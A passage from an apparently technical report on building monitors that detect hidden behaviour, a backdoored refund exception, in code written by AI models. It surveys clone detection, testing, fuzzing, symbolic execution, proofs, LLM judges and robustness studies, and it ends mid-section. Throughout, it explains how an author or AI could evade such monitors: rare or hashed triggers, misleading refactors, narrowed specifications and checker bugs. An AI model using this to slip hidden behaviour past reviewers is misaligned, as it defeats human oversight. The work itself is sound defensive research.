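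Renaming and safe reordering don't change the graph, and inserted code adds points and arrows but usually leaves the existing ones unchanged. GPLAG therefore searches for the original graph inside the suspect program's graph, pairing points of the same type so that the arrows between them match.

Requiring a complete match would make GPLAG easy to fool. If two separate loops count with `i` and `j`, a copier can use `i` for both, which merges two points in the program's graph into one. GPLAG therefore accepts a match that covers at least 90 percent of the original's points. Liu and colleagues reasoned that changing more than a tenth of a graph without breaking the program takes almost as much work as writing new code, but coding agents have since weakened that assumption.

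In their main test, Liu and colleagues spent two hours disguising join, a 667-line Linux program that combines lines from two files. They reordered statements, swapped loop types, rearranged conditions, and inserted code wherever Moss or JPlag still found a match. GPLAG matched all six functions it compared in less than a tenth of a second. But the test covered only one program and only the kinds of disguise that they had designed GPLAG to withstand.

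On larger programs, GPLAG's speed depends on a filter that skips pairs of functions if their mixes of statement types differ too much. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results from comparing three programs with exact copies of themselves.

| Program | Lines | Functions compared | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bc (calculator) | 8,526 | 56 | 63 matches, 251 seconds | 60 matches, 0.06 seconds |
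| less (text viewer) | 15,737 | 107 | 125 matches, 1,171 seconds | 114 matches, 7 seconds |
| tar (archive tool) | 18,166 | 83 | 110 matches, 853 seconds | 89 matches, 123 seconds |

A few pairs that hit the limit of 100 seconds per pair took most of the time. Every function should match itself once, so at least 27 of tar's 110 matches paired different functions. The filter reduces both the time and these false matches, but if a copier pads a function with many statements of one type, the mix of statement types changes and GPLAG may discard the pair without comparing the graphs.

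To save time, GPLAG ignores the arrows that run from conditions to the statements they control. An extra "if" around a statement therefore doesn't disturb the match, but the graph no longer shows when each statement runs. A monitor needs that information, because the refund exception is an ordinary "return True" that depends on the wrong condition. If the arrows were put back, a needless "if" could break matches, since the statement inside it would no longer depend directly on the condition outside. Maisch and colleagues list needless control flow among the common refactoring disguises, along with moving code into new functions. Moving code should also make matching harder for GPLAG, which compares one function at a time and may not find 90 percent of the original in any one piece.

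GPLAG could not match the two refund functions even if someone adapted it to Python. The ten-line version has 12 points: three inputs, two assignments, three conditions and four returns. The three-line version has only five, and a match would have to cover 90 percent of the 12.

### Recording what happens at run time

Some values are hard to avoid computing, however someone writes the program. A program that averages 4, 6 and 11 will normally produce 21 and then 7. In *Value-Based Program Characterization and Its Application to Software Plagiarism Detection* (2011), Jhi, Wang and colleagues used this idea to compare compiled programs. Their tool runs both programs on the same input, records values that derive from that input, and discards incidental ones such as memory addresses. It then finds the longest series of values that appears in the same order in both recordings. The values need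 not be adjacent, so useless calculations that a copier inserts can't break up a match as they do in JPlag.

The method recognized 34 copies disguised by SandMark, a research obfuscator, and programs disguised by several other obfuscators. It takes a lot of computation because the tool runs each program in an emulator, which imitates a processor in software, and traces the input through every instruction.

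*Semantics-Based Obfuscation-Resilient Binary Code Similarity Comparison with Applications to Software Plagiarism Detection* (Luo, Ming and colleagues, 2014) compares the meaning of basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no branch in the middle. The tool works out a formula for each result of a block in terms of the block's inputs. A theorem prover then checks whether two formulas always agree, as `y + y` and `2 * y` do. The tool then looks for the longest series of equivalent blocks along paths through the two programs, again allowing gaps. The proofs cover only individual blocks, so the comparison of whole programs is approximate. The method can take a lot of computation because the prover may have to check many pairs of blocks.

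Cheers, Lin and Smith, who tested 11 plagiarism detectors on altered student programs, built their own behavioral detector, BPlag, in 2021. It explores each program's possible executions, records the program's behavior as a graph, and compares the graphs. BPlag was more accurate than five common detectors and less affected by pervasive rewriting, but it was slower.

None of these three methods would help much against the refund exception. A function without the exception behaves the same as the ten-line version on every request from an ordinary account, so a high similarity score between them is correct but doesn't reveal how the code treats account 7316.

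### Testing against a reference program

In differential testing, a tester runs the suspect program and a trusted reference program on the same inputs and investigates any difference in their outputs. For the refund function, the reference can be a single line that returns `amount <= 200 and days <= 30`. Rewriting the suspect program in another style doesn't affect the verdict, because the rewritten version gives the same outputs on the same tests.

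Rare triggers are the main difficulty. If a fraction p of inputs reveals the hidden behavior, n random tests will find it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the shop has 10 million accounts instead of the earlier 10,000, and every test requests a refund outside the policy, since the exception doesn't affect other requests.

| Random tests | Chance of finding the exception |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
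| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

After 100,000 tests without a disagreement, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 300 of the 10 million accounts have an exception. A 95 percent chance of finding a single such account requires 30 million tests. These might take a minute for such a short function, but they take five weeks if each test lasts a tenth of a second, as it easily could in a larger system. An author can also make the trigger rarer by requiring one particular amount out of 10,000 as well as the right account, which raises the number of tests needed to 300 billion.

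Choosing tests from the specification doesn't solve this. The Ethereum Foundation's *Specs as Models* (2026) notes that passing a million random tests doesn't guarantee that they covered every distinct class of input, and recommends deriving the classes from a specification. For the refund policy, the resulting tests would include requests just above and below 200 dollars and 30 days. They would catch an ordinary mistake at either limit, but the policy doesn't mention account numbers, so a tester working from it would have no reason to try 7316.

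If an AI model's task is to speed up or translate existing software, the old version can serve as the reference program. For new software, writing a reference may be as much work as writing the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, suggest using formal models, which are runnable mathematical descriptions of a program, as references.

Andrews and Zhang (2026) test such models on a large scale in *Formalizing CPython*. They had AI agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. That should catch most copying mistakes, but the table above shows that it would do little to catch a trigger someone had deliberately made rare.

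### Finding rare inputs without guessing

Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on random testing by keeping any input that reaches new code and trying small changes to it. This works well if the program checks a secret piece by piece. Finding a four-digit code one digit at a time takes at most 40 attempts, compared with up to 10,000 for guessing the whole code.

The refund function compares the whole account number at once, so a nearly correct guess reaches no new code. Some fuzzers address this by recording both values in each comparison. Such a fuzzer would record 7316 on the first request to the ten-line version and could try it next. But if the program compared a cryptographic hash of a long secret instead, the fuzzer would record only the hash and could not feasibly recover the secret from it.

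Coverage reports can also show which code no test has reached. In the ten-line refund function, thousands of ordinary tests would leave the fifth line unexecuted, which is a good reason to read it. In the three-line version, every line runs on every request, so a report of which lines ran would show nothing unusual. A monitor that relied on such reports could therefore change its verdict after an equivalent rewrite, even though the monitor runs the code.

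Symbolic execution avoids guessing altogether. It runs a program with symbols in place of input values, follows each path, and records the conditions for taking it. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for an input that breaks the policy on that path. For the ten-line function's path through line five, the solver has to satisfy

account = 7316, and (amount > 200 or days > 30).

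The solver might return a request with account 7316, amount 201 and days 0, which breaks the policy. It needs no more work for 10 million accounts than for 10,000. Applying the same procedure to the policy and the three-line version also reveals the exception.

The analysis is difficult because programs can have many paths with complex conditions. Twenty "if" statements in a row can create more than a million paths, and a loop may create an unlimited number. Hashes and calls to outside services whose code is unavailable are also hard for solvers to handle. An author who wants to defeat the analysis can place such code before the hidden behavior, much as Moser and colleagues disguised constants in malware. A monitor should report any paths the analysis didn't explore instead of counting them as safe.

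*Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, by the software verification company Theorem Labs, describes a way to combine testing with reasoning about a program's structure. With ordinary testing, a bug that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests to find. Theorem aims for a method where the effort rises only by a fixed amount each time the bug becomes ten times rarer. It demonstrates the method on a past bug in how Anthropic's software selected the most likely next words. That bug was an accident, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method works on code written to resist it.

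Even a tool that reaches the hidden code may not flag the result as wrong. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, and an improper refund doesn't cause one. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In the refund example, the reference program or the written policy provides the rule to check refunds against.

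### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Unlike differential testing, an equivalence checker tries to cover every input. For the two refund functions, it uses a solver to look for whole numbers that make their answers differ. The solver would find none, which would show that the functions agree for every such account, amount and delay. If the checker also allowed Python's "not a number" value, the solver would find the disagreement described earlier.

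Solvers work best on short, loop-free programs that use fixed-size numbers. Such programs have finitely many possible inputs, so a solver can in principle always find an answer, though some formulas take impractically long. Loops usually require a proof that covers any number of repetitions. Suppose one program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. The proof shows that after i passes the loop's total is i(i + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when i and the total are both zero. If it is true after i passes, the next pass adds i + 1 and gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the formula for i + 1 passes, so the formula holds after every pass. This proof is easy to check, but somebody has to find the right formula first, and by Rice's theorem no program can settle every case.

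AI systems have become useful for that search. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

With such a proof, a monitor can apply its verdict on one version to the other. If people have carefully reviewed one version and an AI model proposes a faster one, an equivalence proof removes the need to review the new version's behavior. But the proof doesn't show whether the original was any good. A proof that the three-line refund function matches the ten-line one would only show that both contain the exception.

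Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent takes less work than proving it, but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. EquiBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages, including pairs that look alike but behave differently. In its hardest categories, the best models scored only modestly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They often relied on how similar the programs looked, which equivalence checking is supposed to avoid. Newer models are much stronger and would probably score higher, but without a proof their answers could still be wrong.

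### Making the author supply a proof

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which lets someone run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. It works as follows:

1. The recipient publishes a policy that states precisely what the program must or must not do.
2. The author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software reads the program and works out the mathematical statement that must be true for it to obey.
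4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this statement.

The author does the hard work of finding the proof, while the recipient only checks it. If someone alters the program afterward, the old proof either fails or still shows that the altered program is safe. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this arrangement suits language models well, because if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

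For the refund function, the policy could require that whenever the function returns "true", the amount is at most 200 and the delay at most 30. The proof is short for a version without the exception, because the only path that returns "true" first rules out an amount or a delay above the limit. If the exception is present, the function violates the policy, so no valid proof exists, whether the function has ten lines or three.

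A monitor that accepts only proved programs will therefore reject a bad program however it is rewritten, provided that the policy and the checker are sound. But an honest rewrite may need a new proof, and if the author can't find one, the monitor will reject a good program. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* suggests that this would have happened often until recently. On 20 programming tasks, successive models up to Claude Opus 4.7 passed tests more often than they completed proofs, by roughly 75 to 95 percentage points.

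### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

With more effort and repeated attempts, models can now produce many proofs about real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a library arbitrary data and check for failures. The project turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input up to a certain size.

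The statements cover 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Under each statement, the test program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks, whereas Tolmach and Klaus note that experts spent years on seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. The seL4 proof covers much more, though, because it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

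These proofs concern compiled programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. An old proof also still applies after a rewrite that leaves the machine code unchanged, as renaming a variable usually does. A rewrite that changes the machine code needs a new or repaired proof.

The guarantees hold only within the project's model of a computer, which assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running Linux on RISC-V. This processor design is much less common than the x86 chips in most servers and PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 Linux program, including its standard C library. Leip believes it is the first such proof published.

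### What a valid proof can leave out

The refund function with its exception would satisfy every property in Anthropic's project, because it returns "true" for account 7316 without crashing or misusing memory. A proof rules out only what its policy forbids, so the shop needs a policy about refunds. Proofs can cover policies about money. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, for example, describes proofs about the Monad blockchain that include fee solvency. That work also found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

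The refund policy above forbids improper approvals but not improper refusals, so a function that rejected every customer would satisfy it. To exclude both, the policy would have to require the function to return "true" exactly when the request is within the limits.

The untrusted author must not decide what the policy says. An author could add the assumption that the account is "a standard customer account" and define that term to exclude 7316. The proof would then be valid but would not cover account 7316. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that did something similar, apparently without intent. Asked to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim no longer applied to anything and could be proved. They also cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of faulty specifications. A person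 should therefore read the policy and its definitions, even if nobody reads the proof.

The proof must also be about the real program. If a model reads the source code and writes its own mathematical version, it may leave out the line that matters. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that was asked to formalize part of Etcd, a widely used database, and returned more or less the specification from an academic paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. They recommend using a fixed program to translate the code instead, ideally a verified one.

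Finally, the checker and the software around it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept, although Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a small verified checker. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. The proof did not cover the runtime. Honest authors will rarely benefit from such flaws by accident, but an AI model trying to hide something could search for them. Running every proof through a second, independently written checker would make that harder.

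## Using language models to judge rewritten code

Proofs and reference programs require an exact description of what the code should do, and many projects don't have one. Teams on those projects will probably ask a language model to read the code and report any problems, as OpenAI does with its engineers' changes. The model's input includes the number 7316, which JPlag ignores, but also names, comments and layout that could mislead the model.

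Research on finding security flaws offers the best evidence of how model judges handle rewritten code. A rewrite that preserves the code's behavior leaves a flaw in place, so a good judge should find it in both versions. But models' answers vary between runs, so a judge may miss a flaw after a rewrite by chance. Researchers therefore have to compare success rates over repeated runs on both versions.

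### Everyday edits that hide known flaws

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, first looked at successive versions of open-source projects. An agent often found a flaw in one version and missed it in the next, although the flaw was still there and the code did the same thing. In the networking library Mongoose, the only difference was that one version put two function calls in separate files. In that version, the agent no longer connected the calls, followed false leads and used up its budget.

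The researchers had a language model describe about 2,000 changes that programmers had made to C and C++ code. They grouped the descriptions into 48 kinds of edit, such as moving repeated statements into a shared function, checking a return value, or taking a fixed calculation out of a loop. They then had a model apply each of the 21 most common kinds to other codebases, without telling it where the flaws were.

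Zhu and colleagues told each agent that a codebase contained a flaw, but not where it was, and asked for an input file that would trigger it. An attempt succeeded if the file crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. The agents could read the code but not build or run it. Each attempt had a default budget of two dollars. The table shows how often they succeeded. Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness are the tools that let a model search files and run commands.

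| Model and tool | Original code | After everyday edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Code | 30% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% |
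| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% |

Everyday edits to the code lowered the average success rate from 32.8 to 19.1 percent. Zhu and colleagues also tried six synthetic rewrites from earlier robustness studies, including deleting comments, renaming, and inserting code that never runs. These lowered the average only to 26.9 percent. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex was 63.3 percent on the original code, 45.0 percent after synthetic rewrites, and 36.8 percent after everyday edits. It fell to 20.0 percent when the researchers combined three everyday edits, each of which alone left it at 33 percent or more.

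The number of changed lines did not predict how much harm an edit did. The most harmful kind of edit typically changed 368 lines, while a kind of renaming that changed more than 7,000 did less harm. A few edits helped. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 16.7 to 26.7 percent after an edit that added locks around shared data. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) similarly notes that obfuscation has sometimes helped models detect flaws, depending on which surface cues it altered.

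### More money, more reasoning and rewriting the code first

Zhu and colleagues then tried to restore the lost performance, testing GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex on six of the edits that had reduced it most. At the default settings, the model's success rate was about 33 points lower on the edited code than on the original.

Raising the budget above the default of two dollars per attempt made no difference on the original code. On the edited code, it increased the success rate until the budget reached four dollars, when the rate leveled off at about 42 percent. With eight dollars, the gap between the success rates on original and edited code was still 19.8 points, though this was more than a third smaller than the gap at the default budget.

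Money had a limited effect because the agent exhausted its budget in only 20 percent of a sample of 109 failures. In the rest, it produced an input file that triggered nothing and stopped with budget left. Failed attempts were also shorter, averaging about 7,100 tokens of output, compared with 8,700 for successful ones. A monitor that stops early with a wrong answer gives no warning that it failed, whereas one that runs out of budget can at least report that it did not finish.

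More reasoning helped much less on edited code than on the original. On the original code, the success rate rose from 20.0 percent with no reasoning to 63.3 percent at the high setting. It fell to 58.3 percent at the maximum setting, probably because the extra reasoning used up the two-dollar budget. On the edited code, the success rate never exceeded 33.2 percent, even at the maximum setting.

The researchers also let the agent rewrite the code before searching it. Unlike in rule-based normalization, the model decides what to simplify. The agent had a budget of eight dollars to make the flaw easier to find, and then ran the usual search. In one version of the test, it was told nothing about the edits. In another, it was told that someone had altered the code to resist analysis, and in a third, it was also told which kind of edit was used.

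Even with that last piece of information, rewriting raised the success rate by only 3.5 points on code with everyday edits, compared with 25.9 points on code with synthetic rewrites. Synthetic rewrites tend to leave obvious damage, such as meaningless names, which a model can replace with sensible ones. Everyday edits, such as a shared function or an added check, look like normal programming, so nothing marks them as changes to undo. An agent that knows the kind of edit still has to work out which of many similar-looking passages to change.

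A model asked to simplify code might also remove hidden behavior because it looks like a mistake, so a monitor that uses this method should still check the original code.

### How far to trust the result

The main test used few tasks. Zhu and colleagues drew them from a varied pool of 186, which they had selected from the 1,507 known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark. Nearly all the success rates they report are multiples of one thirtieth, which is what ten tasks with three runs each would produce.

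The significance test doesn't remove this concern. All nine combinations of model and tool did worse after the edits. If the edits had no effect, all nine results would change in the same direction by chance only 0.4 percent of the time (2 in 512). This makes it likely that other agents would also do worse on these tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about other tasks, because all nine combinations were tested on the same small set.

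The choice of tasks could also have exaggerated the drop. The main test included only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. Success varies between versions of the same program, so this selection favors tasks whose original version happens to be unusually easy. Almost any edited version would then look harder, just as students chosen for an excellent score on one exam tend to score lower on the next.

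To check for a selection effect, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on eight tasks drawn at random from the pool of 186. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 66.7 to 36.6 percent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 20.8 to 9.8, and Claude Opus 5 from 8.3 to 2.6. The sample is again small, but the drops are proportionally at least as large as in the main test, so selection is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Familiarity may be part of the explanation. The agents also did worse when the researchers applied four of the edits in reverse, for instance by copying a shared function back into each place that used it, so the original text itself may have been easier for them. These are public projects with published flaws, and the models may have seen the original code, or even a discussion of the flaw, during training. A monitor would not have this advantage with a newly written program, so its success rate might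 be closer to the lower figures even before anyone rewrote the code.

The researchers tested whether the edits preserved behavior but did not prove that they did. They ran each project's own tests, replayed inputs collected during 48 hours of fuzzing, and confirmed that a known input still triggered the flaw. They also checked 63 edits by hand and found 58 fully equivalent. The other five changed how the program handled a missing value, in one case using a default where the original would have crashed. These differences probably don't explain the drop in success, because edits that only reorganized code reduced success by 14.1 points on average, about as much as edits that added checks (13.8 points).

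### The attacker's position and the monitor's

In Zhu and colleagues' study, the searching agent is an attacker, and the edits are meant to protect the software's owner until someone repairs the flaw. A monitor is in much the same position as the attacker, because both have to find a problem at an unknown place in someone else's code, usually without a clean version for comparison. A failed search, which protects the owner in the study, would mean that a monitor had missed the problem.

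The attacker has to produce a file that triggers the flaw, which is harder than just flagging the code, as a monitor does. Some agents may have suspected the right function, which would have been enough for a monitor, but failed to work out the exact input. The agents also could not run the program, although many monitors can. The success rates therefore probably understate how often the same models would notice something wrong.

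Other differences between the study and code monitoring favor the attacker. The model is told that a flaw exists, so it never has to decide whether a program is clean, and the study does not measure false alarms. The flaws were accidental, and the edits were made without regard to where the flaws were. Someone hiding behavior on purpose could target the edits at the code that contains it. The flaws were also memory errors and similar faults, which have recognizable forms, while an unauthorized refund breaks only the shop's own policy.

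The refund function is also too short to show this kind of failure, because a model can read all ten lines without having to search for the relevant code. Most of the difficulty in Zhu and colleagues' test seems to come from searching a large codebase, where a small reorganization can send an agent to the wrong part of the code. Agents generally found the flaws more easily when edits were restricted to functions involved in the crash than when edits were allowed anywhere, which suggests that changes far from a flaw can also distract the agent.

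### Smaller drops in other tests

Two other studies found that individual rewrites hurt agents' performance much less. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) used security puzzles in which an agent must recover a secret value from a Python program. It rewrote 16 puzzles in various ways and tested them on 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

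| Rewrite | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Renaming | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditions that never hold | 95.1% |
| Added functions that nothing uses | 94.3% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four additions combined | 64.0% |
| Renaming, then all four additions | 55.7% |
| An off-the-shelf obfuscator | 28.4% |

As in Zhu and colleagues' study, combining rewrites did more harm than using any one of them alone. Programs with combined additions were about as long as programs with a single kind, so length alone doesn't explain the larger drop. Having the models reason more also made little difference here.

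The agents failed differently, however. Nearly 98 percent of failures came from reaching a limit of 200,000 tokens, and only about 1 percent from submitting wrong answers. Agents made almost twice as many tool calls on the combined rewrites, searching for key terms and reading the code around them. An agent that can check its answer has a reason to continue until it succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' agents couldn't run the program to check theirs, which may be why they so often stopped with a wrong answer.

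Renaming barely affected the agents in Honarvar and colleagues' study, but it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 63.3 to 30.0 percent in Zhu and colleagues' test. The choice of new names probably explains much of the difference. Honarvar and colleagues drew names from lists of programming words or generated random strings, while Zhu and colleagues had a model choose them, and it often picked names that were misleading in context. Names chosen by a fixed rule did less harm. Plausible but false names apparently mislead a model more than meaningless ones do.

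Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested agents that repair reported bugs in whole Python projects. They combined four models with two agent tools and ran each agent 40 times on each of 54 bugs, 20 times on the original project and 20 on rewritten versions. The share of bugs fixed fell by at most 6.7 percentage points on the rewritten versions, and the drop was statistically significant in only 6 of 16 set-ups. Even when the agents succeeded, they often had to do more work, and their costs rose by up to 23 percent.

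Unlike Zhu and colleagues' agents, these agents had a bug report describing the problem. The rewrites also targeted only about 7 percent of the lines in a typical case. Some agents recognized the strange code, looked up the project's history and restored the older version. A monitor could do the same for a change to existing software, but not for a new program, which has no earlier version.

No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen 3.6 lost 0.2 points with one tool and 5.2 with the other, on the same set of bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop of all in one set-up and the smallest of the four models in another. So a builder can't assume that a model that was robust in someone else's results will stay robust with different tools or code.

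### Correct verdicts with the wrong reason

A judge can also flag a bad program for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models whether C and C++ code was flawed and why. The main test used 114 real flaws, with the code before and after each repair. The models gave the wrong explanation for 30.3 percent of their correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, correctly flagged one function but identified a harmless line as the flaw and described the faulty line as "good practice".

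This matters because a person usually has to act on the monitor's report. If a judge flags the refund function because of the 30-day limit, a reviewer may check the limit, find it correct and approve the code with the exception still in it.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether models still explain flaws correctly after the code is rewritten. They took 100 small programs from a standard test collection, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and applied 26 kinds of equivalent rewrite. Their score accounts for both misses and false alarms, and counts a flaw as found only if the model also gives the right cause. Rewriting lowered the average score from 53.5 to 26.8. When the researchers told the models which type of flaw to look for, rewriting lowered it from 62.0 to 47.5.

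Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69 to 23 without this guidance, but only from 96 to 80 with it. A monitor might benefit similarly from being asked a specific question, such as whether any request outside the refund policy can be approved, rather than being asked to find problems in general. But it would then need a question for every kind of harm it is supposed to catch.

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The small programs were also easier than real software. As an exception, Claude Sonnet 4's score with guidance rose from 51 to 58 after rewriting, and the model pointed out the added code in its explanations. The oddities a rewrite leaves behind can evidently lead a model to check the code more closely.

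### Accuracy does not guarantee robustness

In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues tested whether the judge with the best score on ordinary code is also the hardest to mislead. They used six general-purpose models and UniXcoder, an older and much smaller model that they trained to find flaws. UniXcoder was the most accurate on unaltered C and C++ functions, with a score of about 0.85, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the others.

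Rewriting the code changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by about 4 percent on average, followed by UniXcoder's at 6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 changed by about 19 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are largely unrelated. Seven models are too few to establish this firmly, and six of them had almost the same accuracy before rewriting, so a link would have been hard to detect. The results still show that models with similar scores on ordinary code can differ greatly once the code is rewritten.

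Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5.2 lost 55 percent of its successes when the code was edited, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 30 percent, yet Mythos still found nearly twice as many flaws in the edited code. The most accurate agent on the original code was also the most accurate after the edits. A builder who cares about misses should therefore compare how many bad programs each judge catches after rewriting, as well as how far its score falls.

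### Training on rewritten code

The most common defense is to train a model on rewritten examples. *VulnScout-C* (2026), a detector for flaws in C code, uses the simplest form of this defense. During training, it randomly renames variables and swaps equivalent expressions, such as `i++` and `i = i + 1`, each with a probability of 20 percent. The label stays the same, so the model learns that these differences don't matter.

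A more demanding form, adversarial training, looks for the rewrites that most confuse the model. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, applied it to sequences of equivalent rewrites. Suppose L(θ, p, y) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about program p, whose correct label is y. Ordinary training chooses θ to make the average of L small. Adversarial training instead makes the average of

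max L(θ, T(p), y)

small, where the maximum is over all the allowed sequences of rewrites T. In practice, the search for the worst rewrite is only approximate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that models trained this way were significantly more robust, across several programming languages and model designs.

The gain depends on which rewrites the training includes. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme note that earlier studies consistently found improvement when models were trained and tested on the same kind of rewrite. When they tested models on kinds left out of training, the improvement did not carry over. Montaruli and colleagues' retrained package scanner likewise gained little on real uploads.

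*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of models for code, warns that training on poorly chosen rewrites can also make a model worse on ordinary programs. It calls for tools whose rewrites are provably correct. Otherwise, a faulty rewrite might remove a flaw while the program is still labeled as flawed, and the model would learn to raise false alarms.

Adversarial training is expensive and requires full access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model from a developer doesn't have. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) proposes a method that works with an existing model, without training or full access to its parameters. The method reports a certified boundary, which is how much a program can change while the model's verdict is guaranteed to stay the same. The guarantee covers only the kinds of changes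 the method was designed for.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that more training data will solve the problem, because today's models have probably already been trained on huge numbers of everyday edits in public code and still make mistakes on them. That is a reason for caution, but including two versions of a program in the training data is different from training a model to give both the same verdict. Zhu and colleagues did not try the latter, though their collection of everyday edits could supply examples for it.

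### Training a model to explain its verdict

Training a model to explain its verdicts may also make it less dependent on the code's appearance. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five fairly small open models to find flaws in C and C++ functions. They trained one version of each model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts with step-by-step explanations. A larger model wrote the explanations after being given the correct answers. They then applied seven mild rewrites, such as renaming, adding spaces and adding code that never runs.

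The models trained only on verdicts lost 3.9 to 7.2 points on a score that combines misses and false alarms. Those trained on explanations mostly lost about 1 point or less, but they missed more flaws. One of the DeepSeek models caught 73 percent of the flawed functions when trained on verdicts alone and 46 percent when trained on explanations. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that can't construct a complete argument that the code is flawed tends to call it safe.

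Another test was whether the models could tell a flawed function from its repaired version, which is often nearly identical. This resembles telling the refund function from a copy without the exception. Models trained only on verdicts for flawed functions and unrelated harmless ones also flagged about 95 percent of the repaired functions. They had apparently learned to recognize the kind of code in which flaws occur. Training on explanations reduced this false alarm rate for one Llama model from 94 to 65 percent.

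Even models trained on both the flawed and repaired versions did poorly. With explanations, they were right only 52 to 54 percent of the time. More than half of the functions were flawed, so flagging every function would have been slightly more accurate. Mistakes in the training data may explain some of this, since only more than half of the labels in each source collection are guaranteed to be correct. But when a judge is this inaccurate, rewriting the code can't make it much worse, so its stability under rewriting is not a good reason to trust it.

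## Building a layered monitor and testing it under rewriting

A model judge can read the number 7316 and still overlook it in a large project. A solver will find the exception, but only if someone has written down the refund policy. Someone building a monitor can layer these methods so that code that gets past one still has to get past the others.

| Layer | Purpose | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
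| 1. Written policy | defines the forbidden behavior | reviewers disagree about the same program |
| 2. Limits on the code accepted | keeps programs easy to analyze | authors keep needing exemptions |
| 3. Inspection of original and normalized code | finds suspicious code even without a full specification | equivalent versions get different verdicts |
| 4. Tests and proofs | compare behavior with the policy or a reference program | timeouts, unexplored paths, lines that no test runs |
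| 5. Human review | settles what the tools cannot | reviewers pass bad programs that someone planted |

A program should pass only if every applicable layer passes it. If a tool can't finish its check, a person should review the program. The order of the layers saves work, because solvers need a policy to check against and work poorly on tangled code, and people have time to read only a small part of the incoming code.

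### The policy and the limits on code

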